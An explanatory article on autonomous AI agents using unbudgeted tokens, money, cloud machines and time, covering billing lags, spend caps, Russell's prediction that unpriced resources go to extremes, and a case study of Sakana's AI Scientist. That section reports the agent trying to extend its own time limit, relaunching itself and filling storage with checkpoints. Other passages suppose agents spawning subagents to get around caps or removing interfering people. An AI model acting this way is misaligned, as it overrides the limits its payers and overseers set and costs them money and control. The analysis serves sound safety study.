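# Unbudgeted consumption of compute, money and time by autonomous agents

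## How agents use compute, money and time, and what limits them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and running code over many steps with little or no supervision. Providers charge for each token (a short word or part of one) that the model reads or writes. The programs that the agent starts occupy machines, and the run takes time, which somebody may be paying for by the hour. Some agents have used far more of these resources than anyone intended, by lengthening their own time limits, relaunching themselves, repeating paid requests for hours or renting cloud machines that nobody had agreed to pay for. Most of these cases are single incidents, usually reported by the people who were billed.

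### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it results, restarts it and enforces limits. It combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text with a tool's name and settings, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, each with its own loop, to do part of the task.

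The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, regardless of cost. Unless the harness's builders limit steps, minutes or tokens, the run lasts as long as the model keeps making tool calls, and Bolin says an agent could make hundreds in a single turn. The model may even control a time limit. In Codex, for example, it can set the timeout for a shell command when it writes the call.

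### Why long runs cost more than they seem to

A model keeps nothing in memory from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the history each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands, file contents and error messages, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over 100 steps it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens, although the run has added only 200,000 tokens of new text. Doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the total, so a 200-step run reads 40.2 million tokens.

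The figure of 2,000 tokens is realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with Codex and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On steps where the history grew, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex.

Caching greatly reduces this cost. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse the computation it has already done, and it charges less for that part. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists fresh input for Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens and cached input at $0.50. Caching cuts the input cost of the 100-step run above from $50.50 to about $6.20, of which $4.95 is for rereading 9.9 million old tokens and $1.25 is for storing the 200,000 new ones. The discount is larger on Claude Fable 5.1, where cached input costs a fortieth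 as much as fresh input.

Caching saves a lot of money, but the cost of a run still grows faster than the number of steps. Bolin points out that with cache hits, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than with its square. But the customer still pays for every cached token at every step, so the cached run costs $6.20 at 100 steps and $22.40 at 200. The discount also depends on an exact match. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex lost the cache because it listed its tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next.

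Harnesses have a second remedy, compaction, which replaces the history with a summary once it passes some threshold. If a harness did this at 200,000 tokens and the summary took up almost no room, a run of 1,000 steps would read about 101 million tokens instead of a billion. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of such methods, points out that a threshold limits the largest single prompt but not the total. Trimming can also raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which cutting 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised it by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

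In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, rereading made up 59.5% of the cost at list prices, even though 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. The model's own writing made up 11.2%. The median session cost $0.61 and the average $9.70, while one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. With costs this skewed, even dozens of sessions under a dollar are a poor guide to what the next long one will cost. The sessions came from researchers logging their own daily work, so the figures may not hold for other users.

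A high bill does not mean that the task required the spending. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. When the same model repeated the same problem, its most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest on average. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Success rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think it likely that the models had no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and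 stop. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### What an agent can use up, and who pays

Tokens are only one of the things an agent can consume.

| Resource | What the charge depends on | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text read and written, per million tokens | The owner of the account or key that the agent uses |
| Metered requests | Each call to a paid interface, such as a search or data service | The account holder at that service |
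| Cloud machines | Time switched on, busy or idle | The owner of the cloud account |
| Storage | Volume kept, until somebody deletes it | The owner of the cloud account |
| Running time | Hours of a hosted session, or of the machine underneath | Whoever rents or owns the machine, and whoever is waiting |

Running time can also cost money. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour for a session of its hosted agents, but only while the session is running. An agent that ran without a break for a 30-day month would add $57.60 to its token bill.

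Who pays for tokens depends on the contract. A metered API charges the customer for every token, while a flat subscription shifts much of the cost to the provider until the customer reaches the plan's usage limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, a $200 monthly Codex subscription buys usage worth roughly $5,000 to $6,000 at metered prices. The same hour of work can therefore be nearly free to the user or quite expensive, depending on whether the agent uses a subscription login or an API key. In a company, the agent often draws on the budget of someone other than the person who started it.

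### Alerts, hard caps and the billing delay

People often use "budget" to mean either an alert that spending has passed a threshold or a hard cap that stops the spending. In ordinary cloud accounts, it has mostly meant an alert.

Budget alerts also arrive late. When a program rents a machine from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, an activity log records the launch within minutes, but the cost takes longer to appear. AWS refreshes its billing data at least once a day and uses that data to update its budgeting tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. It warns customers that they may exceed a threshold before they receive an alert. Customers can also set a budget to trigger an action, such as blocking new machines, but the trigger depends on the same delayed data. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, a report from July 2026, puts the lag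 at up to 24 hours and argues that such controls suit mistakes made at human speed.

InfoQ reports two examples. In one, an agent ran up $6,531 on AWS while preparing to scan a hobbyist network. In the other, a three-person agency with a normal AWS bill of $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had copied access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models. The agency had planned a small chatbot on a cheap model and expected to pay under $100, but its keys gave access to all of Bedrock, and AWS had enabled every model by default. Because thieves spent the money, the case doesn't show how agents behave, but it does show how much can be spent before a late alarm. At an even pace, $14,000 a day is about $580 an hour, so a delay of 8 to 12 hours would allow between $4,700 and $7,000 of spending.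 In both cases the owners learned of the spending from their credit cards.

AWS's separate tool for detecting unusual spending could not have helped the agency. It did not cover Claude models on Bedrock at the time, and it needs ten days of history for a newly adopted service before it can flag anything. AWS added the Claude models on 19 August (AWS, 2026), but the tool still only sends alerts and does not stop spending.

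A prepaid balance can stop an agent when the money runs out, but only if the balance doesn't refill automatically. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. He had set his token wallet to add $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out. Many of his staff have spending limits and must ask before exceeding them, but he had no limit. Jenkins blames much of the waste on the agent's mistakes, but also on his own habit of chatting with it and approving each next step, so the agent was not working alone.

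Larger organizations also have trouble with budgets that are only planned figures. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on Amazon's internal metrics, that one Claude job cost $1.8 million, overshot its budget by 860% and failed.

Hard budget caps began to reach ordinary cloud customers only in the second half of 2026. *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) argues for them because a warning email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep. Willison expects that most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000, although the usual objection to caps is that a business does not want its website to fail because a budget ran out. Under Willison's proposal, customers could remove the cap by ticking a box.

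The tools providers have built so far are narrower than that. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses chosen services once their estimated cost passes the monthly budget. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) notes that the cap covers four services, including Google's Gemini models, but not ordinary rented virtual machines. Google also still bills for whatever a customer uses between reaching the cap and the moment the pause takes effect. AWS announced a monthly spend limit in September, at first for a limited number of customers. It uses forecasts to block new resources about seven days before the project would reach its limit and to pause idle ones about five days before. These early steps work when spending rises gradually, but an agent that can spend a month's allowance in an afternoon is too fast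 for them, and the customer then depends on how quickly the final pause takes effect.

Permissions can partly replace a spending cap without using billing data. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the agency's loss, recommends rules that forbid large machines, along with alarms triggered by launches. An agent that can start only small machines can still waste money, but more slowly.

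### What counts as unbudgeted

Unbudgeted consumption here means consumption of any size that was not approved by the payer or by someone entitled to commit the payer's money. Giving an agent a key that can rent any machine in a catalogue does not by itself approve renting the biggest one. Even a two-dollar charge is unbudgeted if the user had told the agent to stay within a subscription. Jenkins's $1,000 is a borderline case because he had authorized each refill in advance but had never decided on a total.

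High spending is not necessarily unbudgeted. In 2026 Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source agent OpenClaw, posted a screenshot that showed $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI usage in 30 days. His team of three ran about 100 Codex agents, which used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests to review code, look for security flaws and write fixes. The average of about 79,000 tokens per request is consistent with agents rereading long histories. Steinberger had chosen a faster, more expensive mode, and Tom's Hardware quotes his estimate that the bill would have been around $300,000 without it. OpenAI employs Steinberger and covers the cost, and he describes the spending as research into how people would build software if tokens were no constraint. Whether or not the work was worth the money, the payer had agreed to the spending, so it was not unbudgeted, though it was about 200 times the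 $6,531 that the scanning agent cost its operator.

When nobody had agreed to the spending, the bill alone is not enough to explain why the agent kept going. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has predicted that an optimizer will often push whatever its objective omits to extreme values, which would account for some of these cases but perhaps not all. The agent may have been optimizing for its task with the cost left out, in which case showing it a running total would have changed nothing. Or it may not have known the cost because nobody had shown it.

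## The prediction that unpriced resources are used to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, in which Lanier (2014) argued that fears of AI taking over distract people from more ordinary harms. Russell's argument requires only a capable decision maker and an objective that omits something people care about, so it applies even if machines never become conscious or hostile.

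For a coding agent, the n variables might be whether the tests pass, how long the run takes, how many tokens it reads, how much money it spends and how many machines it rents. If the objective depends only on the tests, k is 1 and the other four are unpriced resources, which the agent can use up without scoring worse.

### Why linear problems have their optima at corners

The prediction is easiest to see when everything is linear, so that each extra unit of a variable adds as much as the one before. If the first machine-hour is worth using, so is the thousandth, and the best amount is either none or all that is available.

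Strang (2016), in *Linear Programming*, gives an example with four homework problems. A PhD charges $5 an hour and a student $3, and each solves one problem an hour. A machine charges $8 an hour and solves two. The possible ways of dividing the work form a triangle. At each corner, the PhD, the student or the machine does everything, for $20, $12 or $16 respectively. Divisions that cost the same lie on a plane. At a cost of zero the plane misses the triangle, and as the cost rises it moves closer until it first touches the triangle at a corner. Here that is the student's corner, so the cheapest plan is to give the student all the work. If the student's wage rises to $4 and the machine's falls to $7, the cheapest plan switches directly to giving the machine all the work.

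If the objective leaves out the student's wage, the student does all the work whatever the wage is. At an actual wage of $100 an hour, the homework costs $400, though the machine would have done it for $16.

The student's hours go to their maximum because they help get problems solved. A variable with no effect on the objective could end up at any value, since nothing would push it to an extreme. The "often" in Russell's sentence therefore matters. His claim covers resources that help with the task, and it applies much less to resources that an agent simply wastes.

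### Objections to the claim

Most returns are not linear. Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, discusses a maxim of spacecraft design that the best choice almost always lies somewhere in the middle, whereas linear programming puts it at a corner. He explains that a problem can be nearly linear over its useful range and still bend enough at the edges to pull the optimum back. When a model does put the optimum at an extreme, Cook suspects that something unrealistic in the model pushed it there. An objective that treats money as free is unrealistic in this way. But diminishing returns alone don't bring the optimum back to the middle, because when money is free, spending more is still better as long as each extra dollar adds some value.

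Another objection is that the claim isn't obviously true, because much depends on how ambitious the goal is. One critic, writing on a forum for AI safety researchers, imagines an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and new inventions 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world yields astronomically many. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible will prefer to take over the world. If the goal is 15 widgets, or anything from 20 to 30, the AI can apparently just do its job while the other variables stay close to where people would want them.

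The same critic then finds a weakness in the objection. Suppose the AI loses points according to the square of its distance from 15. Its expected loss is then

(average output − 15)² + variance of output.

Suppose an AI minimizes the expected squared difference between its output and a target of 15. This loss is the squared difference between average output and 15, plus the variance of output. Efficient production makes the first term zero, but the variance stays above zero as long as machines break down and suppliers run late. If output is 13 or 17 with equal probability, the average is exactly 15 and the expected loss is still 4. Although the output target is modest, minimizing the loss means pushing variance as close to zero as possible, which the AI can do by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who might interfere.

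Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, makes a similar argument about goals that an agent either meets or doesn't. In his example, an agent has to fill a cauldron with four buckets of water and gets no credit for a fifth. It can still raise the chance that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling it, in case one of them fails. He also imagines a designer who forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, so the agent builds other agents to move the rest. An agent could get around a spending cap in the same way if the subagents it starts get their own allowances.

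The online essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extremes are likely only when an agent knows its environment perfectly, and that an agent with a lot left to learn would gather information first and avoid steps it couldn't reverse. One commenter replied that the prediction that unpriced resources are used to extremes follows from optimization theory, and that the essay had not considered whether the search for information would itself go to extremes. The commenter seems to have the better case on spending. An agent that doesn't count money will hesitate to spend it only if it may need the money later for the same task. Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to run more searches and tests, which cost money.

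### The version with a shared resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the idea into theorems. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot is given a proxy objective that depends on only J of those attributes, where J is smaller than L, and that increases whenever one of the J attributes increases. All L attributes share one constraint, so at its limit raising one means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing the proxy within the constraint until it is as close as possible to its maximum. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, suggests thinking of the shared resource as money.

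The first theorem is that if the state of the world settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy settles at its minimum. To see why, suppose the state has settled with a missing attribute still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state had not settled. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, lists Russell's claim among the ideas that the paper formalizes.

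Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 for each, or 20 in total. Suppose the system instead maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. It ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. In a plot of the optimization, the designers' utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Good early results from an incomplete objective are therefore weak evidence that later results will be good.

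Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. First, the minimum of at least one missing attribute must be low enough, since reaching a minimum need not be a disaster. Second, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or undesirable. If the attributes contribute to utility and use up the resource independently of one another, the second condition holds when returns diminish to nothing and the amount of resource used per unit never falls to zero. This condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot could optimize some proxy forever while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

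The model needs only two attributes to describe an agent's spending, the chance of success and the money left in the account. If the proxy counts only success, the balance falls to its minimum. That minimum is zero for a prepaid balance that doesn't refill. For a cloud account that bills in arrears, it may be far below zero, depending on how much debt the provider allows. A hard cap raises the minimum, so it limits the loss even if the agent's objective still ignores money.

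The theorems' assumptions do not all fit language-model agents. The theorems assume a robot that keeps going until it is near the maximum, but an agent may stop well before that. They also assume that the proxy always rises with its attributes, so more is always better, which excludes tasks with a clear finish. The robot optimizes only its proxy, while a model trained on human writing and feedback may be somewhat reluctant to waste money even when nobody mentions it. Finally, the robot gives up the neglected attribute in order to gain something, so the theorems give no reason to expect an agent to send the same failing request a thousand times.

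Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant. This robot can do no harm, but for money that would mean spending nothing, so the practical version is a fixed allowance. The second is for a person to check at regular intervals and revise the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot might do anything between checks, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it doesn't waste resources, the person can benefit as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks. Cloud billing violates that last condition, because an agent can spend heavily before the cost data arrive.

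### How much to spend on one task

Suppose a task is worth $100 and an agent that spends r dollars on it succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−r/10). The first $10 buys a 63% chance of success and the next $10 raises it to 86%. After that, every additional $23 divides the chance of failure by ten.

With cost counted, the agent should maximize

100 × (1 − exp(−r/10)) − r.

Spending one more dollar adds 10 × exp(−r/10) dollars of expected value. That falls to $1 when r is 10 × ln 10, or about $23, so the agent should stop there. At that point it succeeds 90% of the time and its expected profit is about $67.

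Without the "− r" term, every extra dollar improves the score. At $100 the chance of failure is below 0.005%, so all further spending combined can raise the chance of success by less than 0.005 percentage points, which is worth under half a cent. But $1,000 still scores higher than $100, so the agent keeps spending until something stops it, such as an empty balance, a time limit or the owner seeing the bill.

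An agent that counts the cost but gives it too little weight falls between these two cases. If it counts only a fraction c of each dollar, its best amount is 10 × ln(10/c).

| Part of the cost that counts | Best spending | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $23 | 90% |
| A tenth | $46 | 99% |
| A hundredth | $69 | 99.9% |
| A thousandth | $92 | 99.99% |
| None | No limit | Approaches 100% |

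An agent that ignored 99.9% of the cost would still stop before spending $100. On a task like this one, giving money slightly too little weight is therefore unlikely to explain a bill in the thousands. Either the agent gave the cost no weight at all, or something other than weighing costs and benefits kept it going. This result depends on returns diminishing quickly, as they do here.

The prediction also requires success to keep rising with spending, however slightly. If success reaches its maximum at $40 and stays there, an agent with no cost on spending does equally well with $40, $400 or $4,000. Russell's claim then doesn't predict how much it will spend. The agent's habits from training or the defaults of its harness will determine the amount, whereas even a tiny price on spending would make $40 the best choice. True ties may be rare, since Yudkowsky's agent with the cauldron can always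 make success a little more certain. But a rented server left running after the job is done is a fair example, because neither keeping it nor shutting it down affects the task.

### When to give up

Many agents spend money on repeated attempts and have to decide when to stop. Suppose each attempt costs $3 and success is worth $50. The agent doesn't know its success rate and starts with a uniform prior, treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two.

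*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, describes the one-stage look-ahead rule, which is to stop as soon as stopping now is at least as good as taking exactly one more step and then stopping. The rule can stop too early, because two more steps may be worth taking when one is not. It is optimal if, once its condition for stopping is met, the condition stays met whatever happens next, though problems with no last step need some extra conditions. The condition stays met here because another failure only lowers the chance of success, and a success ends the task.

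After 14 failures the next attempt is worth 50/16, or $3.13, so the agent should pay $3 for it. After 15 failures it is worth 50/17, or $2.94, so the agent should give up, having spent $45. The $45 matters to the decision only as a record of 15 failures. An agent that follows this rule solves the task 15 times out of 16 and spends about $10 on average, because most successes come early.

If cost is left out, the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, because each attempt has some chance of working. Under this prior it is certain to succeed eventually, but the expected number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit. Most runs are short, but the rare long ones are long enough to make the average infinite. A cap of 1,000 attempts would bring the average cost down to about $22, though about one run in a thousand would still cost the full $3,000. Compared with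 stopping after 15 failures, the cap of 1,000 costs $12.50 more per task and gains about $3 in value.

### Where the two explanations overlap

The explanations "the agent was optimizing with the cost left out" and "nobody showed the agent the cost" overlap a good deal. Russell's prediction starts from a missing cost and concludes that use will be extreme. Finding that a prompt never mentioned money therefore confirms part of the premise. It doesn't show whether the agent spent the money because spending served its task, or whether showing it the price would have made any difference.

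The second point is hard to judge because nobody writes down a language model's objective as a formula. Training shapes what the agent tends to pursue, and the instructions shape what it pursues on a particular run, so a sentence about the budget may change the objective as well as inform the agent. If training has left the agent even slightly reluctant to waste money, spending still has a small price when the prompt doesn't mention cost. In the $100 task, a small price limited spending to $92, while a price of zero set no limit.

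A cost can fail to influence an agent in four ways, and the retry problem shows how they differ. Suppose the task is in fact impossible, so every attempt fails.

| What is wrong | Retry problem | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cost not in the objective: the agent sees the $3 but gives it no weight | Never stops | A hard cap, or training or instructions that make cost count |
| Cost not visible: the agent would weigh the cost but sees no price | Never stops, if it treats the attempts as free | A price and a running total |
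| Cost misestimated: the agent takes each attempt to cost $0.30 | Stops after 165 failures and $495 | Accurate figures |
| Lack of progress not noticed: the agent knows the price but goes on expecting even odds | Never stops | A count of failures, or a harness that detects stalled runs |

In the last row, the agent counts every dollar correctly and still spends without limit. If it keeps estimating its chance of success at above 6%, spending $3 on another attempt to win $50 always looks worthwhile. So a run that never ends doesn't establish that cost was missing from the objective. Bai and colleagues suspected this kind of failure in the models they tested.

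The tenfold price error in the third row raises the bill from $45 to $495. In the $100 task, the same error only doubled the bill, because success became nearly certain after the agent had spent a modest sum. In the retry problem, the chance of success shrinks slowly, so a small price error keeps an agent going for a long time.

### Four tests for a case

Russell's prediction fits a case best if the spending helped with the task, continued up to some outside limit, would have stopped when the task ended, and did not fall when the agent learned the price.

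An agent's response to a stated price or cap can help explain its overspending. If it slows down once it sees a running total, it probably just lacked that information before. If it sees the total and carries on, its objective may give no weight to the resources it uses, although an agent that overestimates its chances of success would also carry on. Experiments can compare runs with and without a stated budget. A single incident usually offers only one run, so the evidence has to come from the log, for instance from a point where the agent read a price or met a limit. An agent that finds a way around a cap it knows about provides much stronger evidence than one that had no way of crossing the cap, because the second agent's response was never tested.

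An optimizer that can spend money without penalty will buy whatever raises its chances of success, such as a faster machine or a second check of the results, but it has no reason to buy something that cannot help. The fair test of whether spending serves the task is what the agent had grounds to expect when it spent the money, because a reasonable experiment may turn out to be useless. Resending the same request to a service that has already refused it for a permanent reason fails even this generous test, and suggests a stuck loop or a failure the agent did not notice.

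If an agent stops spending when its task ends, the money was a means to the task. Charges that continue after the task usually have an ordinary cause, such as a server that nobody shut down, but they could also mean that the system has come to pursue resources for their own sake. Russell's essay predicts that capable systems will acquire resources because these help with their assigned tasks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a small formal model that even a slight reward for a means can make it optimal to stay with the means and never pursue the goal. Checking whether spending stops doesn't work for open-ended assignments such as "keep improving this", which have no end.

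Judging whether spending exceeds any plausible need takes a benchmark, such as a cheaper run on the same task or the price of hiring a person. The benchmark has to allow for ordinary variation between runs, which Bai and colleagues found to be about twofold on average and thirtyfold at the extreme. An agent that spends $46 where $23 would have been best is within that range. So is Amazon's failed Claude job, which cost less than ten times its budget, so the ratio alone cannot show whether the agent was optimizing without a price on resources or just having a very bad run.

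## The AI Scientist and other agents that lengthened their time limits

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. During testing, the system tried to extend the time limit its developers had set, and press reports described an AI that rewrote its own code. The published prompts and code support a more ordinary explanation, though parts of it remain uncertain.

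### What the AI Scientist could edit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a pipeline in which a language model such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 or GPT-4o proposes research ideas, searches the literature to check that they are new, runs experiments and writes the paper. Another agent then reviews the paper using the guidelines of a major conference. A paper cost about $15 to produce, mostly for the model calls used in coding and writing.

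For each topic, the researchers gave the system a template containing a small working experiment. Aider, a coding assistant, edited the experiment script, experiment.py. After each edit, the harness ran the script and returned the results. If the script crashed or ran for more than 7,200 seconds, the harness sent back the error and Aider could try again, up to four times. Each idea could have up to five experiments.

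The two-hour limit was generous. A batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight graphics processors, or just under two processor-hours per idea. An experiment that ran on one processor until it hit the limit used about as much processor time as a typical idea took in total. The limit applied to each run, not to the whole idea, so five experiments with four two-hour attempts each would take 40 hours.

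The prompt for this stage contained the idea, the maximum number of runs, the baseline results and the command for starting each run. It did not mention a time limit, so the model would have no information about the limit until a run failed.

### The three events

In a passage on safe code execution, Lu and colleagues report three events and warn that the system had very little sandboxing (limits on what a program can access or use up).

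In one run, the model edited the experiment script to include a system call that started the script again, and Python processes multiplied until somebody intervened. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) identify the call as os.system in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour. This function makes a program wait until the command it started finishes. When a script uses it to launch itself, each copy waits for the next, and the processes pile up with nothing to end the chain.

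In another run, the model edited the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network in training, after every update. Researchers normally save one occasionally so that they can resume after a crash. The files took up nearly a terabyte, about what 10,000 updates would produce at 100 megabytes per file.

The third kind of event apparently happened more than once. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the model sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the run. In the example that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, it changed the limit from two hours to four. Sakana AI published screenshots of this edit and of the relaunch, which include the model's notes. Before editing the time limit, the model wrote that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed modifying experiment.py to increase the limit or add some way to handle timeouts. According to its note on the relaunch,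 the purpose was to start the next experiment automatically.

All of these accounts come from the developers. Two of the developers, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also helped to write *AI Finds A Way*, so the later account is not an independent check on the earlier one. The two accounts differ slightly on the relaunch, which ended with human intervention in the 2024 account and with a crash in the 2026 one. Neither includes a count of these incidents, though the system produced hundreds of papers. Lu and colleagues write only that the model "attempted" to extend the limit, so it is unclear whether any experiment ever received the four hours.

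The same passage describes a helpful change that the model made unasked. The developers had forgotten to create the results folder in one of their templates, and every run that went on to produce a paper found and fixed the error. The harness reported a timeout much as it reported a crash, as a failure that required a change to the script. A model that repairs whatever stops its script may well treat a time limit as the same sort of problem as a missing folder.

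### Whether it changed its own code

In its announcement, Sakana AI described the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script" to increase its chance of success. Ars Technica, as excerpted by Slashdot, reported that the system had begun "modifying its own code". *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from the library and publishing standards body NISO, quotes the same opening paragraph with a milder phrase, "attempting to modify its own experiment code". The word "experiment" matters because editing the experiment was this agent's job, whereas an agent that rewrites its harness changes the software that controls it.

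The more alarming interpretation spread quickly. In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, interpreted the events as a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal will seek the same useful means, such as computing power, storage and copies of themselves. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future whom Mowshowitz quotes, was more cautious and thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

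A commenter on the forum LessWrong who writes as nostalgebraist then went through the released code and disagreed on almost every point. On the time limit, nostalgebraist argued that Aider edits experiment.py, while the harness that runs this script and enforces the limit is in a separate file, perform_experiments.py, which the model cannot modify. The edit in the screenshot compares the current time with a variable called og_t0. The released harness makes no such comparison, but the released experiment templates use a variable of that name for timing, so the edit was probably to a time check inside the experiment script. None of the released templates contains such a check, and nostalgebraist supposes that an earlier version did.

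Nostalgebraist blames the relaunch on the prompt, which contained the sentence "After you complete each change, we will run the command", followed by the command and an instruction in capitals that the proposed change must use this format. The developers meant that the harness would run the script, but a model could easily take it to mean that its change should include running the command. The model's note about starting the next experiment automatically fits this explanation well. Nostalgebraist considers the checkpoints a plain mistake that wasted time and storage.

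The developers' accounts show that the model edited the experiment file. Lu and colleagues place the relaunch code there. Dharna and colleagues refer to the system's "own execution scripts", but the same caption places the os.system call inside the experiment script. For the time limit, the model's notes list experiment.py as the file to change. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model edited the harness. The claim that the model escaped a sandbox is also weak. Dharna and colleagues describe a controlled sandbox with fixed time limits, but the developers wrote in 2024 that there was hardly any sandboxing.

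The screenshots match none of the logs that the developers released, so outsiders cannot see the script before the edit. A comment next to the time check may have marked it as off limits, or the model may have written the check itself. The edit would have had no effect with the released harness, which stops the script after two hours whatever the script contains.

The model had permission to edit the file, but the extra time would still count as unbudgeted. The developers had decided that an experiment should get two hours, and the model tried to take four without asking, although it broke no rule that it could see. One reader who was not alarmed by the behaviour compared the model to a junior engineer who raises the timeout on a failing test to make it pass, but added that an agent that treats a human barrier as an obstacle is misaligned whatever its reasons.

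### Which of the events served the task

The longer time limit is the only one of the three events that plausibly served the task, since an experiment that needs three hours can't finish under a two-hour limit but can under a four-hour one. Neither the prompt nor the automated review counted the time used, so the premise of Russell's prediction holds.

The size of the edit fits the prediction less well. Lu and colleagues write that the model extended the limit "arbitrarily", but in the published example it doubled the limit to four hours. An agent that gave no weight to machine time and had only a few attempts left would do better to remove the limit or set it to a week, in case four hours was also too short. Doubling looks more like a programmer's usual response to a timeout message. It could also mean that the agent gave machine time a little weight.

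The edit is not a clear case of an agent getting around a known cap, because the model's only information was that a run had stopped after 7,200 seconds. That did not show whether the limit was a budget or a default somebody had typed in without much thought. A far more informative test would be a rerun with a sentence added to the prompt, stating that two hours was the most the developers would pay for. If the model then made its experiment faster, the missing information would explain the original edit.

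There was also little optimization inside the system. It can use review scores from finished papers to generate the next round of ideas, but Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews so that they could run the work in parallel. The model therefore got no reward during the run for a paper that scored well. Any tendency to use more machine time to get results would have come from its earlier training.

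The relaunch did not help the task. Normally the model sees the results of one experiment and edits the script before the next. A script that restarts itself skips the edit, so each copy runs the same code. If the model was trying to get more computing power, this was a very poor way to do it. The checkpoints hurt the task, because writing a file after every update slows training and makes the time limit harder to meet. Both events used resources without bound, as Russell's prediction would suggest, but neither benefited the agent, so programming errors are a better explanation.

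### Later versions and the value of more compute

The developers later built a version that needs no human template. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes how this version writes its own starting code and then searches a tree of experiments, in which each node is an attempt to repair or improve an earlier one. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers both versions. In the template-free version, each node can run for at most one hour, and the last two of the four stages end when the compute budget is used up. A separate driver program launches the experiments and checks for timeouts, so the experiment code no longer controls the limit.

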